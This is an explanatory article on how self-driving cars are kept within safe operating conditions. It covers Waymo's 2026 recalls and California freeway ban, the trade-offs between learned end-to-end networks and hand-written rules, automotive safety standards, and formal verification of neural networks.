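A car has to detect when it has left its operational design domain (ODD), or preferably when it is about to, and then do something safe. At Level 3 it can prompt the human to take over. At Level 4 it has to find another route or reach a minimal risk condition, usually a stop in a place where other traffic won't hit it.

A car travelling at 65 mph needs about 105 m to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s², which is firm but not an emergency stop. If its sensors can recognise a flood only from 80 m, it will have to brake harder or enter the water, however carefully the developer wrote the ODD. Stopping in a live freeway lane is also dangerous, so the car should first cross to the shoulder, which means changing lanes in traffic in the same heavy rain that caused the flood. The manoeuvre for leaving the ODD therefore has to work in conditions slightly outside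 it.

A car has to recognize the conditions it is supposed to avoid, which brings back much of the long tail of rare situations. To avoid floods, it has to distinguish deep water from a shiny wet road. To avoid smoke, it has to distinguish smoke from fog, steam and exhaust. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, issued a recall involving smoke in July 2026. To avoid closed lanes, a car has to work out which lane a row of cones belongs to, even when a truck has knocked some over.

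Recognizing a situation in order to avoid it is still easier than driving through it. A car that turns away from all roadworks doesn't need to understand a worker's hand signals. But avoiding these situations mostly removes planning, which is easier to verify than perception. The car must still perceive what it has to avoid, and nobody has a precise specification for that.

A cautious detector also reduces coverage. If a car meets an impassable flood once every million miles and its detector raises a false alarm once every 10,000 miles, the car will stop for 100 harmless patches of water for each real flood. Engineers can make the detector less sensitive, but it will then miss more floods.

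A learned planner has a second boundary, which is the edge of what its training prepared it for. Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Learn?*, propose a way to measure it while the car is driving:

competence = (training coverage) × (1 − complexity)

Training coverage is the number of similar scenes in the training data, divided by a target number and capped at 1. Complexity runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the variety of things in the scene, the number of obstacles such as cones and barriers, and the speed and closeness of other road users. If the target is 1,000 examples, a type of scene with 400 examples and a complexity of 0.5 scores 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The developer could make the car slow down or hand over control when the score is below some threshold.

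Braat and colleagues applied the measure to about 250,000 snapshots of driving in Boston and Singapore from the nuPlan dataset, and report that competence correlates with how well a trained planner performs. The measure's weakness is how it decides which scenes are similar. It sorts them by nine patterns, such as driving on a straight road, approaching an intersection or having a vehicle ahead. It can find unusual combinations only of features included in its scene description, which has lanes, crossings, vehicles and obstacles but no water or smoke. A flooded straight road would therefore count as a straight road, which is probably the most familiar scene of all.

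Sometimes a person can detect the boundary for the car. Under rules that California approved in April 2026, emergency officials can electronically mark off an area and require a company to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. The cars can then avoid a fire with only a map and a radio link. This works only once an official knows about the fire, which may be some time after the first car reaches it.

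### Motorway traffic jams under UN Regulation 157

Self-driving systems for motorway traffic jams operate under some of the tightest restrictions. UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, sets international conditions for approving them. Its original version let a car keep its lane without human supervision at up to 60 km/h, on roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing directions of traffic. These few conditions remove oncoming traffic and nearly all questions of right of way.

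So little is left that the regulation can state part of the required driving as a formula. When a slower vehicle cuts in, after moving sideways in plain view for long enough, the car must avoid hitting it if

time to collision > v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

Here v is the difference between the two speeds, and time is measured from when the other vehicle enters the lane. The first term is the time margin a car needs if it brakes at 6 m/s², and the second allows for a delay before the brakes act. At a speed difference of 10 m/s, the car must avoid the collision whenever it has more than about 1.2 seconds before impact. Engineers can test this on a track without first agreeing on what good driving is.

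To approve a system, an authority audits the manufacturer's safety documents, and a technical service tests the car on a track and on public roads. The track tests include a pedestrian in the lane, even though the ODD consists of roads where pedestrians are forbidden. People still walk on motorways despite the ban, for example after a breakdown.

When the car approaches the end of its ODD, it asks the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car normally waits at least ten seconds before it begins to stop by itself. At 60 km/h, it covers 167 m in that time. An amendment that took effect in January 2023 raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes. At that speed, the car covers 361 m in ten seconds, so it has to predict the end of its ODD from more than twice as far away.

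Mercedes-Benz won German approval for its system, Drive Pilot, in December 2021, and BMW began offering a similar system in 2024. Both were limited to 60 km/h at first. Mercedes-Benz later raised its limit to 95 km/h, but left Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class in January 2026, reportedly because demand was low and the system was expensive to build. A car that can drive itself only in motorway jams is of little use to drivers who are rarely in them.

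### Waymo's recalls in 2026

Waymo has a far wider ODD, and in 2026 it narrowed and widened it several times. On 20 April, an empty car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which contains Waymo's account, the car detected water that might be impassable but continued at reduced speed, so the fault was in its response rather than its detection.

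Waymo tightened its weather limits and changed its maps the same day. These restrictions don't require a car to recognise water, but they keep cars off many roads that turn out to be dry. Waymo filed the recall, which covered 3,791 vehicles, on 6 May.

On 11 and 19 April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs announcing closed ramps and into planned freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made what NHTSA's recall report calls operational mitigations. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

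Waymo filed the construction-zone recall, which covered 3,871 vehicles, on 17 June. In its first recall report, published by NHTSA, the company promised software improvements but gave no date for them. The amended report of 2 July describes software that recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards and slows the car when it may be inside one. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned closures and made it possible to use remote staff more. It began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

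The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three cars entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, and that the next day a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. A software update on 6 November was meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days after the update, three more cars drove into lanes closed off with cones.

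California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all five areas that had them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the California order didn't apply. On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls that each covered 4,488 vehicles, one for closed freeway lanes and one for the hand-signal fault. Claims Journal reports that the closed-lane incidents involved no collisions or injuries.

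The remedies differ in whether they took an ability away from the car or improved one.

| Recall | Vehicles | Ability removed | Ability improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded roads (May) | 3,791 | driving where and when fast roads might flood | in development at the time of filing |
| Construction zones (June) | 3,871 | freeway driving, restored from 25 June | recognising construction zones and slowing down |
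| Closed freeway lanes (November) | 4,488 | freeway driving | in development |
| Hand signals (November) | 4,488 | none | staying stopped for an officer, completed 6 November |

Removing freeway driving is much easier to verify than improving it. Anybody with a map and a record of the cars' positions can check that no driverless car has been on a freeway. Checking that the cars now recognise closed lanes requires testing them on many kinds of closure, and the June improvements evidently didn't cover enough kinds.

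Waymo wanted to exclude closed lanes, which make up a tiny part of the freeway network. Its cars couldn't identify them reliably, so it had to exclude all freeways. A broad restriction requires the car to perceive less than a narrow one does, but it rules out far more safe driving.

No such restriction was available for officers' hand signals. An officer can appear at any intersection, so excluding officers by map would require excluding every intersection. Restriction by place or time helps only when the dangerous situation depends on something the developer can know in advance.

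### Lost trips and displaced risk

Freeways matter a great deal to riders. When Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, a passenger could take a driverless car the 45 miles from San Francisco's City Hall to San Jose's airport, according to Police1. Such a trip takes so long on city streets that many people would drive themselves or hire a human driver.

Restricting where and when the car may drive could make the roads more dangerous. Waymo estimates that its cars' rate of serious crashes is 95% below that of human drivers. If that figure is right, and human drivers are about as safe on the excluded trips as on any others, handing those trips to humans reduces serious crashes only if Waymo's cars would be more than 20 times as dangerous there as they usually are. That may be true of driving at speed through a construction zone, but it is unlikely to be true of freeway driving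 as a whole, which is mostly open lanes.

The calculation favours fewer restrictions, but it leaves out that road workers, unlike passengers, have no say in whether a robotaxi exposes them to risk. The DMV said it imposed the ban because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. A low average crash rate across all trips is also weak evidence that these workers are safe, because construction zones contribute so little to the average. The ban therefore seems reasonable, even if it puts some riders back into human-driven cars.

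Defenders of restriction can also reply that it lets developers collect evidence gradually, while the possible harm is still limited. Under California's rules, a company must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to deploy, and for light vehicles each stage must cover 50,000 miles, according to Fredly (2026) in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*. Waymo's permitted territory has also grown in steps. In November 2025, its Northern California area expanded beyond the San Francisco Peninsula and San Jose, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. A company can also reverse a step quickly, as Waymo did within a day in the flood case.

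But each step provides limited evidence. A situation that a car meets once every million miles has only about a 5% chance of turning up in 50,000 miles of testing. Safe driving inside one ODD is also poor evidence of safety in the conditions a developer adds next, because a car tested only on city streets will never meet a closed freeway lane.

Experience on freeways wasn't enough either. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had driven on California's freeways for years before the company offered public rides there. The first of the construction-zone incidents in the recall came about five months after those rides began. Before it lifts the ban, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo can't gather all of that proof on city streets,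 so it is still testing on freeways, with trained specialists behind the wheel.

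## Replacing hand-written rules with learned networks

Neither restricting a car's routes nor writing more rules deals well with police officers who direct traffic. Developers can instead record how human drivers respond to officers and train a neural network to respond the same way.

### How a network learns to drive

Training usually starts with imitation. Each example pairs x, what the car's sensors recorded at one moment, with a, what the human driver did next with the steering, throttle and brakes. The network is a formula f containing a huge set of adjustable numbers θ, its parameters. Training searches for parameters that make the error small:

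error(θ) = average over all examples of (f(x, θ) − a)²

The training program calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this many times.

The formula has no term for officers. But if drivers in the recordings go through a red light whenever an officer waves them on, a network that ignores officers has a larger error than one that responds to them, so training favours parameters that make the network respond. The network may also cope with scenes nobody recorded, because new scenes usually share features with old ones. For example, an officer in a yellow raincoat waves in much the same way as one in a blue uniform.

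Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, describes a Tesla that moved into the empty oncoming lane to avoid a puddle in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025). The engineers of the rule-based planner RAD had to choose a penalty for using that lane, whereas Tesla's network learned the judgement from human drivers. In another clip, a car ahead spun out on a highway, and the Tesla began braking at about 4 m/s² before the spinning car had hit the barrier and bounced back. PDM-Closed assumes that everyone keeps their current speed and direction, so it would not have predicted the bounce. Tesla chose these clips for a talk, and they don't show how often the network drives this well.

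Tesla's fleet generates the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day, according to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. Most of it is uneventful, so Tesla looks for unusual moments, for example by comparing its model's predictions with what happened, and trains on a small selection.

A network trained to imitate human drivers also learns their bad habits. When Elon Musk demonstrated version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software in August 2023, the car slowed at a stop sign but rolled over the line. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) reports Elluswamy's explanation that only 0.5% of human drivers come to a full stop. Regulators insisted on full stops, so Tesla had to train the network to stop fully, unlike most of the drivers it had learned from.

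Imitation is also weakest in rare situations, where recordings are scarce and human drivers respond inconsistently. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026), a survey of large driving models, describes how developers follow imitation with reinforcement learning. The network drives in a simulator and receives a numerical reward for the result, and training adjusts its parameters to make well-rewarded actions more likely. The simulator can produce as many sudden cut-ins and unusual construction layouts as the developer wants, without endangering anybody.

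Choosing the reward is a way of specifying how the car should drive. Suppose the simulated car earns 1 point per metre of progress and loses 10,000 points for a collision. A manoeuvre with a one-in-1,000 chance of a collision loses 10 points on average, so the network will learn to take that risk whenever it gains more than 10 metres of progress. If the developer raises the penalty to 1 million points, the network will learn to take the same risk only for more than 1,000 metres. Real rewards have many more terms, and developers can't easily predict from them what the car will do at a particular junction.

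The simulator matters as much as the reward. If simulated drivers always brake when the car cuts in front of them, the network will learn to cut in. The same false assumption caused collisions in Hallgarten and colleagues' hand-written lane-change rule, but here it is part of the training environment instead of the planner.

### Modular, end-to-end and hybrid designs

Developers can use learned networks and still keep perception separate from planning. These designs differ in the information that passes between the two.

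| Design | What perception passes to the planner | What engineers can check at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Modular stack | objects, lanes and signals in a format people chose | all of it |
| End-to-end network | learned numbers with no assigned meaning | nothing directly, but the network can produce readable side outputs |
| Hybrid | learned numbers as well as readable objects, lanes and signals | the readable part |

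A readable format is easy to check but can lose information. Suppose perception gives a 60% chance that a shape is a road sign and a 40% chance that it is a person. If it reports only "sign", the planner can't account for the possible person. Engineers can add a probability to the format, but they can't foresee everything a planner might need. Elluswamy cites this loss of information as one of Tesla's reasons for switching to an end-to-end network. Wayve, a British company that supplies driving software to carmakers, also chose an end-to-end network. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, told Fortune (2025) that nobody hand-programmed its car's choice of speed or lane.

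Waymo's design is a hybrid. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, published in December 2025, describes its Foundation Model, which has three main parts:

- A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data and quickly produces both a list of objects and learned numbers that describe them.
- A vision-language model interprets unusual scenes more slowly. If a vehicle is on fire beside a clear lane, it can signal that the car should turn around.
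- A "world decoder" uses both to predict what other road users will do and to generate a path for the car.

The full-size model is too big to run in a vehicle, so Waymo uses it as a "teacher" to train a smaller "student" model. The student does the driving, so it is the model whose behaviour has to be tested.

The term "end-to-end" causes some confusion. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov, quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, says it describes how a model is trained. During training, the error in the car's final path can adjust parameters throughout the model, including those for perception, even if the model has separate parts. By this definition, Waymo's hybrid is end-to-end. Wayve's diagram of its supposedly single network also includes a "safety expert sub-system", according to the article.

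With readable outputs, engineers can compare Waymo's list of objects with what was on the road. If the list omits a pedestrian, they know that perception failed. Waymo made this kind of distinction when it reported that the car on the flooded road had detected the water but responded wrongly. But the decoder also receives the learned numbers, so a correct list doesn't prove that the car chose its path for the right reasons.

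### Did Tesla's software get smaller?

During the 2023 demonstration, Musk said that version 11 had over 300,000 lines of C++ code and that there was "basically none of that in version 12". He was evidently talking about the code that makes driving decisions, since a car still needs ordinary software to read its cameras and operate its brakes. Version 12 had no lines of code for slowing at speed bumps, giving cyclists room or recognising roundabouts. Tesla released it in 2024 as a driver-assistance system, with a human supervising.

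The software now has far fewer lines of code, but the amount of information stored in the car has almost certainly grown. At 40 characters a line, the 300,000 lines of old code take up about 12 megabytes. Musk gave no parameter count for version 12, but Nebot and Berrio Perez put NVIDIA's open-source driving model, Alpamayo, at around 10 billion parameters. At two bytes each, these take up 20 gigabytes, roughly 1,700 times as much as the old code. Tesla's version 14 is about 30 times the scale of version 12, according to the survey.

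A parameter isn't comparable to a line of code. One wrong character can stop a program from working, while a slight change to one parameter usually has no visible effect. A network with 10 billion parameters doesn't contain 10 billion separate decisions, and many of its parameters are probably redundant. But nobody can identify which ones are redundant or which ones make the car stop for an officer.

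The developer also needs a lot of data and code outside the car. Kendall said in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that driving data quickly adds up to tens or hundreds of petabytes. At 100 petabytes, that is 5 million times the size of a 20-gigabyte network. People write the code that selects this data, trains the network, simulates traffic and scores the results. This code doesn't run on the road, but a bug in it can still cause a crash. If a filter wrongly discards night-time scenes with officers, the network will never learn from them, and no one will find the mistake by inspecting the car.

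So version 12 is smaller in only one of the three senses, because it has fewer lines. Tesla made the change so that the car could behave appropriately in more situations, and its behaviour now depends on an extra assumption, that the training data resembles the roads where people use it. The old code would have been a huge job to verify, but an engineer could at least have found and read the lines about stop signs.

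### What the usual checks still reveal

ISO 26262 lists 83 methods for developing safe software. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) worked out what share of the checking methods still apply to a learned component, giving double weight to those that the standard highly recommends. If engineers have no full specification but can understand the implementation, about half of the review and analysis methods and about half of the testing methods still apply. If they have a specification but can't understand the implementation, 97% of the testing methods still apply, but only 26% of the review and analysis methods do. Driving networks usually have both problems to some degree. These figures are based on the edition of the standard in force at the time, and tools for analysing networks have improved since 2018.

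Requirements tracing works well on hand-written code. In version 11, an engineer could presumably trace "stop at stop signs" to particular lines. In a network, the requirement traces to training examples and test scenes. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include an engineer at Wayve, applies this kind of tracing to Wayve's end-to-end system. The paper includes a table that traces requirements, but it treats the dataset as the key item to check and calls for a scored assessment of its quality. Such a table can still reveal that a requirement has no data or no tests, but it can't show whether the network learned the requirement.

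Code review has a similar limit. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018) lists inspection among the ISO 26262 requirements that need special treatment for networks. Reviewers can read the training program and the reward, and they can sample the data for wrong labels, but they would learn nothing from reading the parameters. Tesla has a partial substitute. Elluswamy says that engineers can prompt the driving network to map the space around the car, identify traffic lights or explain a decision in plain language. This is useful for finding faults, but a network could describe a stop sign correctly and still fail to stop. Elluswamy also says that only the control actions matter in the car and everything else is auxiliary.

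Branch coverage measures how many of the code's branches the tests have run, and it becomes nearly meaningless. A typical layer of a network calculates

output = max(0, W × input + b)

where W and b are parameters. One camera image runs every such line, so a single test can achieve almost complete coverage. Elluswamy counts the lack of branching as an advantage, because the calculation takes a predictable time whatever the scene. Researchers have proposed counting instead how many of the network's units have been active in at least one test. But two tests could activate all of a group of 100 units, while the units have 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns of on and off, or about 10³⁰.

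Unit tests carry over to learned networks better than other checks do. Engineers can show the network 10,000 recorded scenes with officers and count how often it does the right thing. In a hybrid, they can also test the perception part on its own. Failures are harder to deal with. Salay and Czarnecki note that ISO 26262 treats every failed test as serious because programmers can fix every error they know about. They add that a trained network normally fails some of its tests. If it fails on ten of the 10,000 scenes, engineers can't fix the failures by correcting ten lines of code.

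A network can also pass a test for the wrong reason. When an officer waves traffic through a red light, the cars in the next lane usually move too. A network that learned to follow those cars would pass nearly every test but ignore the officer on an empty road. Elluswamy acknowledges the danger of such false connections, because 30 seconds of input can amount to 2 billion units of data, which the network must reduce to roughly two numbers, for steering and acceleration. Salay and Czarnecki propose making developers analyse why each test passed or failed, which requires some understanding of how the network reached its answer.

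### Retraining and behaviour that engineers had already tested

When a programmer changes a function in ordinary code, tools can list the other functions that use it, and engineers can concentrate their tests there. Retraining a network can change every parameter at once, so engineers can't narrow their tests in this way.

A toy network with two parameters is enough to show the problem. It adds up a score and stops the car if the total exceeds 0.5:

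score = w₁ × (large vehicle ahead) + w₂ × (flashing red lights)

Each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. At first w₁ = 0.3 and w₂ = 0.1. The car correctly passes a parked delivery truck, which scores 0.3, but it also passes a school bus with its lights flashing, which scores 0.4. The developer retrains on the school bus until it scores 1. Both features are present in that example, so training raises both parameters equally, to 0.6 and 0.4. The car now stops for the bus, but it also stops behind every parked delivery truck, because a truck now scores 0.6. Nobody intended to change how the car treats trucks.

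Including trucks in the retraining data solves this. With a target of 1 for the bus and 0 for the truck, training gives w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, and both behaviours are correct. Developers of real networks mix old examples with new ones for the same reason, to preserve correct behaviour in the situations that someone thought to include.

Tesla also keeps a database of past failures and replays them with each new network in a simulator that generates realistic video for all eight cameras. In one case, an older network passed rather close to a pedestrian, and the newer one moved aside much earlier. The replays are a good check that old faults have stayed fixed, but the database doesn't contain situations that the car has always handled well, and retraining can make the car worse at those too. Tesla builds a separate, balanced set of test scenes, a task Elluswamy calls extremely important but very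 tedious. He gave no figure for how often a new network gets worse at something.

Suppose a network handles 10,000 kinds of situation correctly, and retraining fixes one more but breaks 0.1% of the others. The car now fails in ten kinds of situation it used to handle. Retraining on better data often improves many behaviours together, so the car may well improve overall, but a better average can hide a dangerous loss. Kendall, a committed advocate of end-to-end learning, described finding such regressions quickly as part of a key research problem. Chen and colleagues' plan for Wayve calls for impact analysis and renewed testing after changes. For ordinary code, impact analysis can justify skipping some tests, but it's hard to see which tests could safely be skipped for a fully retrained network.

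### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

The standard ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, and its companion, ISO 21448, covers systems that work as designed but aren't good enough, such as a camera that glare can blind. Neither was written mainly for learned components, so in 2024 ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 on AI safety in road vehicles.

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) explains what ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 26262 each cover, using the example of a network that estimates a battery's charge. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the trained model and the AI system as a whole. ISO 26262 still covers the complete vehicle function and the ordinary code, including code that prepares data for the model. In a battery system, most of the engineering stays under ISO 26262, but in an end-to-end car, the trained model makes nearly all the driving decisions.

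Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers should define the range of inputs the model must handle, set safety requirements for it, check the quality and coverage of its training and test data, and keep monitoring it on the road. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) adds that weaknesses found in operation should lead to new requirements. If a model can't meet a requirement, engineers may have to redesign the system around it, perhaps by narrowing the conditions in which it operates. Skoglund and colleagues also list tests suited to networks, such as adding noise to the inputs and searching for the inputs most likely to cause errors.

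*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) observes that the safety work thus moves from the implementation to data and tools. It criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that somebody has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. A limit of one serious crash per 10 million miles doesn't specify how many pedestrians a detector may miss in a million images. An end-to-end network avoids some of this conversion because its output is the driving itself. But engineers then have to measure serious crashes, which are too rare to count in an ordinary test set.

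Driving software has also begun to include language models. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds that ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 offer incomplete solutions for them. ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment, meaning whether the model pursues what people want. Slow responses also remain a problem.

### The companies' arguments

Waymo favours fewer, larger models but rejects a single model without readable outputs. In August 2026 its head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that pure end-to-end systems were "not able to meet our safety bar at the scale that we operate". He explained that even the largest models sometimes produce false outputs, and a car can't undo a mistake. Waymo therefore keeps readable outputs and adds an independent validation layer that checks each proposed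 path.

Thirumalai gave no measurements of how far the pure systems fell short. Axios also notes that the standard Waymo wants for everyone suits a company with a long head start. But Waymo has far more driverless experience than its rivals, so its judgement deserves some weight. Its recalls over closed lanes and hand signals show that a hybrid can also fail in rare situations.

Elluswamy says Tesla used to prefer separate modules because they were easier to debug, but gave them up because human preferences were so hard to put into code. For example, a car shouldn't brake too late or too early, and the right moment depends on speed and circumstances. This argument is strong for comfort and everyday judgement, but weaker for rules such as stopping at a red light, which lawmakers have already written down. In the 2023 demonstration, the car nearly ran a red light before Musk intervened.

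Kendall's main argument is that the network has to generalise to situations it hasn't seen, because a car meets something new on every drive and no dataset will contain everything. Wayve first drove in Tokyo about four months before it gave journalists rides there in September 2025. When Wayve moved from Britain to the United States, its system needed hundreds of hours of new data to come within 10% of its best performance. By Wayve's own measures, safety and smoothness carried over to new countries almost unchanged, but navigation and the handling of road signs did not.

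Kendall opposes combining a learned driver with hand-written rules, which he thinks can give "the worst of both worlds" or just add cost. He also considers it naive to expect to trace a complex machine's action to a single line of code. But he told Sequoia Capital that the architecture has to support a safety case, and that adding more data and hoping for the best isn't enough.

Aurora, which makes self-driving trucks, combines learning with rules and calls the result "Verifiable AI". In *Aurora's Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving*, its chief executive, Urmson (2024), proposes writing the firm rules of the road into the system as invariants, conditions that must always hold, and letting it learn everything else from expert drivers. He predicts that developers of pure end-to-end systems will end up patching their outputs with code, for example to enforce stops at stop signs, until nobody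 can maintain them. The prediction doesn't fit Tesla's stop-sign problem, which the company first addressed with more training.

Urmson's example of an invariant is that the truck must stop at red lights. Once Aurora adds an exception for officers directing traffic, this rule depends on perception that nobody can fully specify. Invariants are most useful when they have few exceptions and rely on inputs that a machine can measure reliably.

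Waabi, another trucking company, says it has the only "interpretable and verifiable" end-to-end model. It told Autonomous Vehicle International that it rejects both hand-engineered stacks and black-box AI. Its model forms readable descriptions of the scene and reasons from those, so "verifiable" here means that people can inspect the intermediate steps. That is valuable but much weaker than a proof that the truck will behave correctly.

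### Evidence from rare situations

Nebot and Berrio Perez conclude that early operational evidence suggests end-to-end learning handles rare driving situations. They say models trained on very large amounts of driving respond appropriately to construction zones, emergency vehicles and unusual pedestrians without explicit programming. The survey's main figures, though, are Tesla's collision rates away from highways.

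| | Miles per major collision | Miles per minor collision |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | 5.1 million | 1.5 million |
| US average | 0.7 million | 0.23 million |

Tesla's supervised system does about seven times better than the average on major collisions. Much of that advantage exists because the average includes old cars without modern safety features. Nebot and Berrio Perez suggest comparing the supervised system with Teslas driven manually with those features on, which reduces the advantage to 1.7 times. Drivers may also choose to use the system on easier roads or in better weather.

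Even a fair comparison of this kind would measure the network and its human supervisor together. If the software misreads an officer's signals and the driver brakes in time, no collision is recorded. The figures also combine common and rare situations. If rare situations cause 1% of collisions, a network that had a tenth as many collisions in them would reduce the total by only 0.9%, and one that had twice as many would raise it by only 1%. Either effect would be almost impossible to notice among changes in traffic, weather and drivers.

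The figures also don't compare version 11 with version 12, so they can't isolate the effect of replacing rules with learning. A better test would run both versions through the same rare scenes, without a supervisor, and report the results for each kind of scene. The closest public equivalent is the interPlan benchmark, where early learned planners did worse than a simple set of rules and later ones had mixed results. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that most published work on end-to-end driving reports better benchmark scores rather than formal guarantees, and that methods for proving anything about such large networks are much less developed.

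## Proving properties of the networks themselves

Testing a network on 10,000 recorded scenes does not show what it will do in the next one. But a trained network is a fixed mathematical formula, so engineers can try to prove things about it. Usually they try to prove that no input in a given set will produce a forbidden output.

A small network might take the gap to the car ahead and the speed at which the gap is closing, and output an acceleration. The input set could be every gap below 10 m combined with every closing speed above 5 m/s, and the forbidden outputs could be all positive accelerations. A neural-network verifier is a program that tries to prove that no input in the set produces a forbidden output. It ends with a proof, a counterexample (an input in the set that does produce one), or no answer because time ran out.

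### A network with two units

Many of the networks that verifiers handle consist of ReLU units (short for rectified linear unit), which calculate

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A unit is active when z is positive, and it then passes z on unchanged. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. Here is a network with one input and two units:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

Let x run from 0 to 1, and let the forbidden outputs be everything above 0.6. The simplest method is to push ranges through the network one step at a time, which researchers call interval bound propagation:

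1. x is between 0 and 1, so the first unit outputs between 0 and 1.
2. x − 0.5 is between −0.5 and 0.5, so the second unit outputs between 0 and 0.5.
3. y is therefore at least 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and at most 1 − 0 = 1.

These bounds are correct but too loose to rule out an output above 0.6. The output y never gets near 1, because the first unit outputs 1 only when x is 1, and the second outputs 0 only when x is 0.5 or less. The intervals don't reflect that both units receive the same x.

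The remedy is to split the range of x at 0.5, where the second unit switches on, and to keep each unit's output as an expression in x instead of reducing it to a range. Below 0.5 the second unit is inactive, so y = x and runs from 0 to 0.5. Above 0.5 both units are active, so y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. The true range of y is 0 to 0.5, so the property holds. Splitting alone would not have been enough, because plain intervals still give 0 to 1 for the upper half.

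Splitting takes a lot of computation in large networks, so good verifiers first try to avoid it by bounding each unit's output between two straight lines. When x runs from 0 to 1, the second unit's output is never more than 0.5x and never less than x − 0.5. Subtracting these bounds from x shows that y lies between 0.5x and 0.5, which gives the verifier the exact range without splitting. The choice of line matters because "never less than 0" is also true of the second unit, but it would have given an upper bound of 1. The verifier α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois, adjusts its lines by gradient ascent, much as training adjusts a network's parameters. In a network with many layers, even the best lines leave the bounds slightly loose, and the error builds up from layer to layer until the verifier has to split after all.

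### Why the cases multiply

A unit is undecided if some allowed inputs make it active and others make it inactive. This gives two cases, and the unit acts as a linear formula within each. Each additional undecided unit can double the number of cases, as each yes/no condition can in hand-written code, so n undecided units give up to 2ⁿ cases. For 300 units, that is up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases.

Often most of the cases are impossible. Ten units that switch at ten different values of a single input can produce only 11 combinations, but ten units that each depend on a separate input can produce all 1,024. The difficulty therefore depends on how many inputs may vary, and by how much, as well as on the size of the network.

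Clever bounding can't always remove the remaining cases, because logic puzzles can be written as networks. The 3-SAT puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies a whole list of conditions such as "a or b or c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the unit ReLU(1 − a − b − c) outputs 1 when that condition fails and 0 when it holds, so one unit can check one condition. *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, describes formal verification of networks as NP-complete. A verifier that was fast on every network could also solve 3-SAT and many other hard problems quickly, and nobody has found an algorithm that does.

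### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

The standard early test was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has five inputs describing the two aircraft, 300 ReLU units in six layers and five outputs, one for each possible advisory. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a solver that extended a classic method for linear problems to ReLU units and split a unit into cases only when necessary. They checked ten properties, one of which is roughly that the network must not output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

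The original checks on the ACAS Xu neural networks took from seconds to days, and some never finished (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each check. MathWorks now offers users of its engineering program MATLAB a worked example of verifying these networks, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*.

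The competition's main track had 3,373 problems in 24 groups. α,β-CROWN won, as it had every year since 2021. Running on a rented machine with one graphics processor, it solved 3,164 problems (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two people at Stony Brook University produced it in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code. The 2026 ranking has 13 tools, up from seven in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025).

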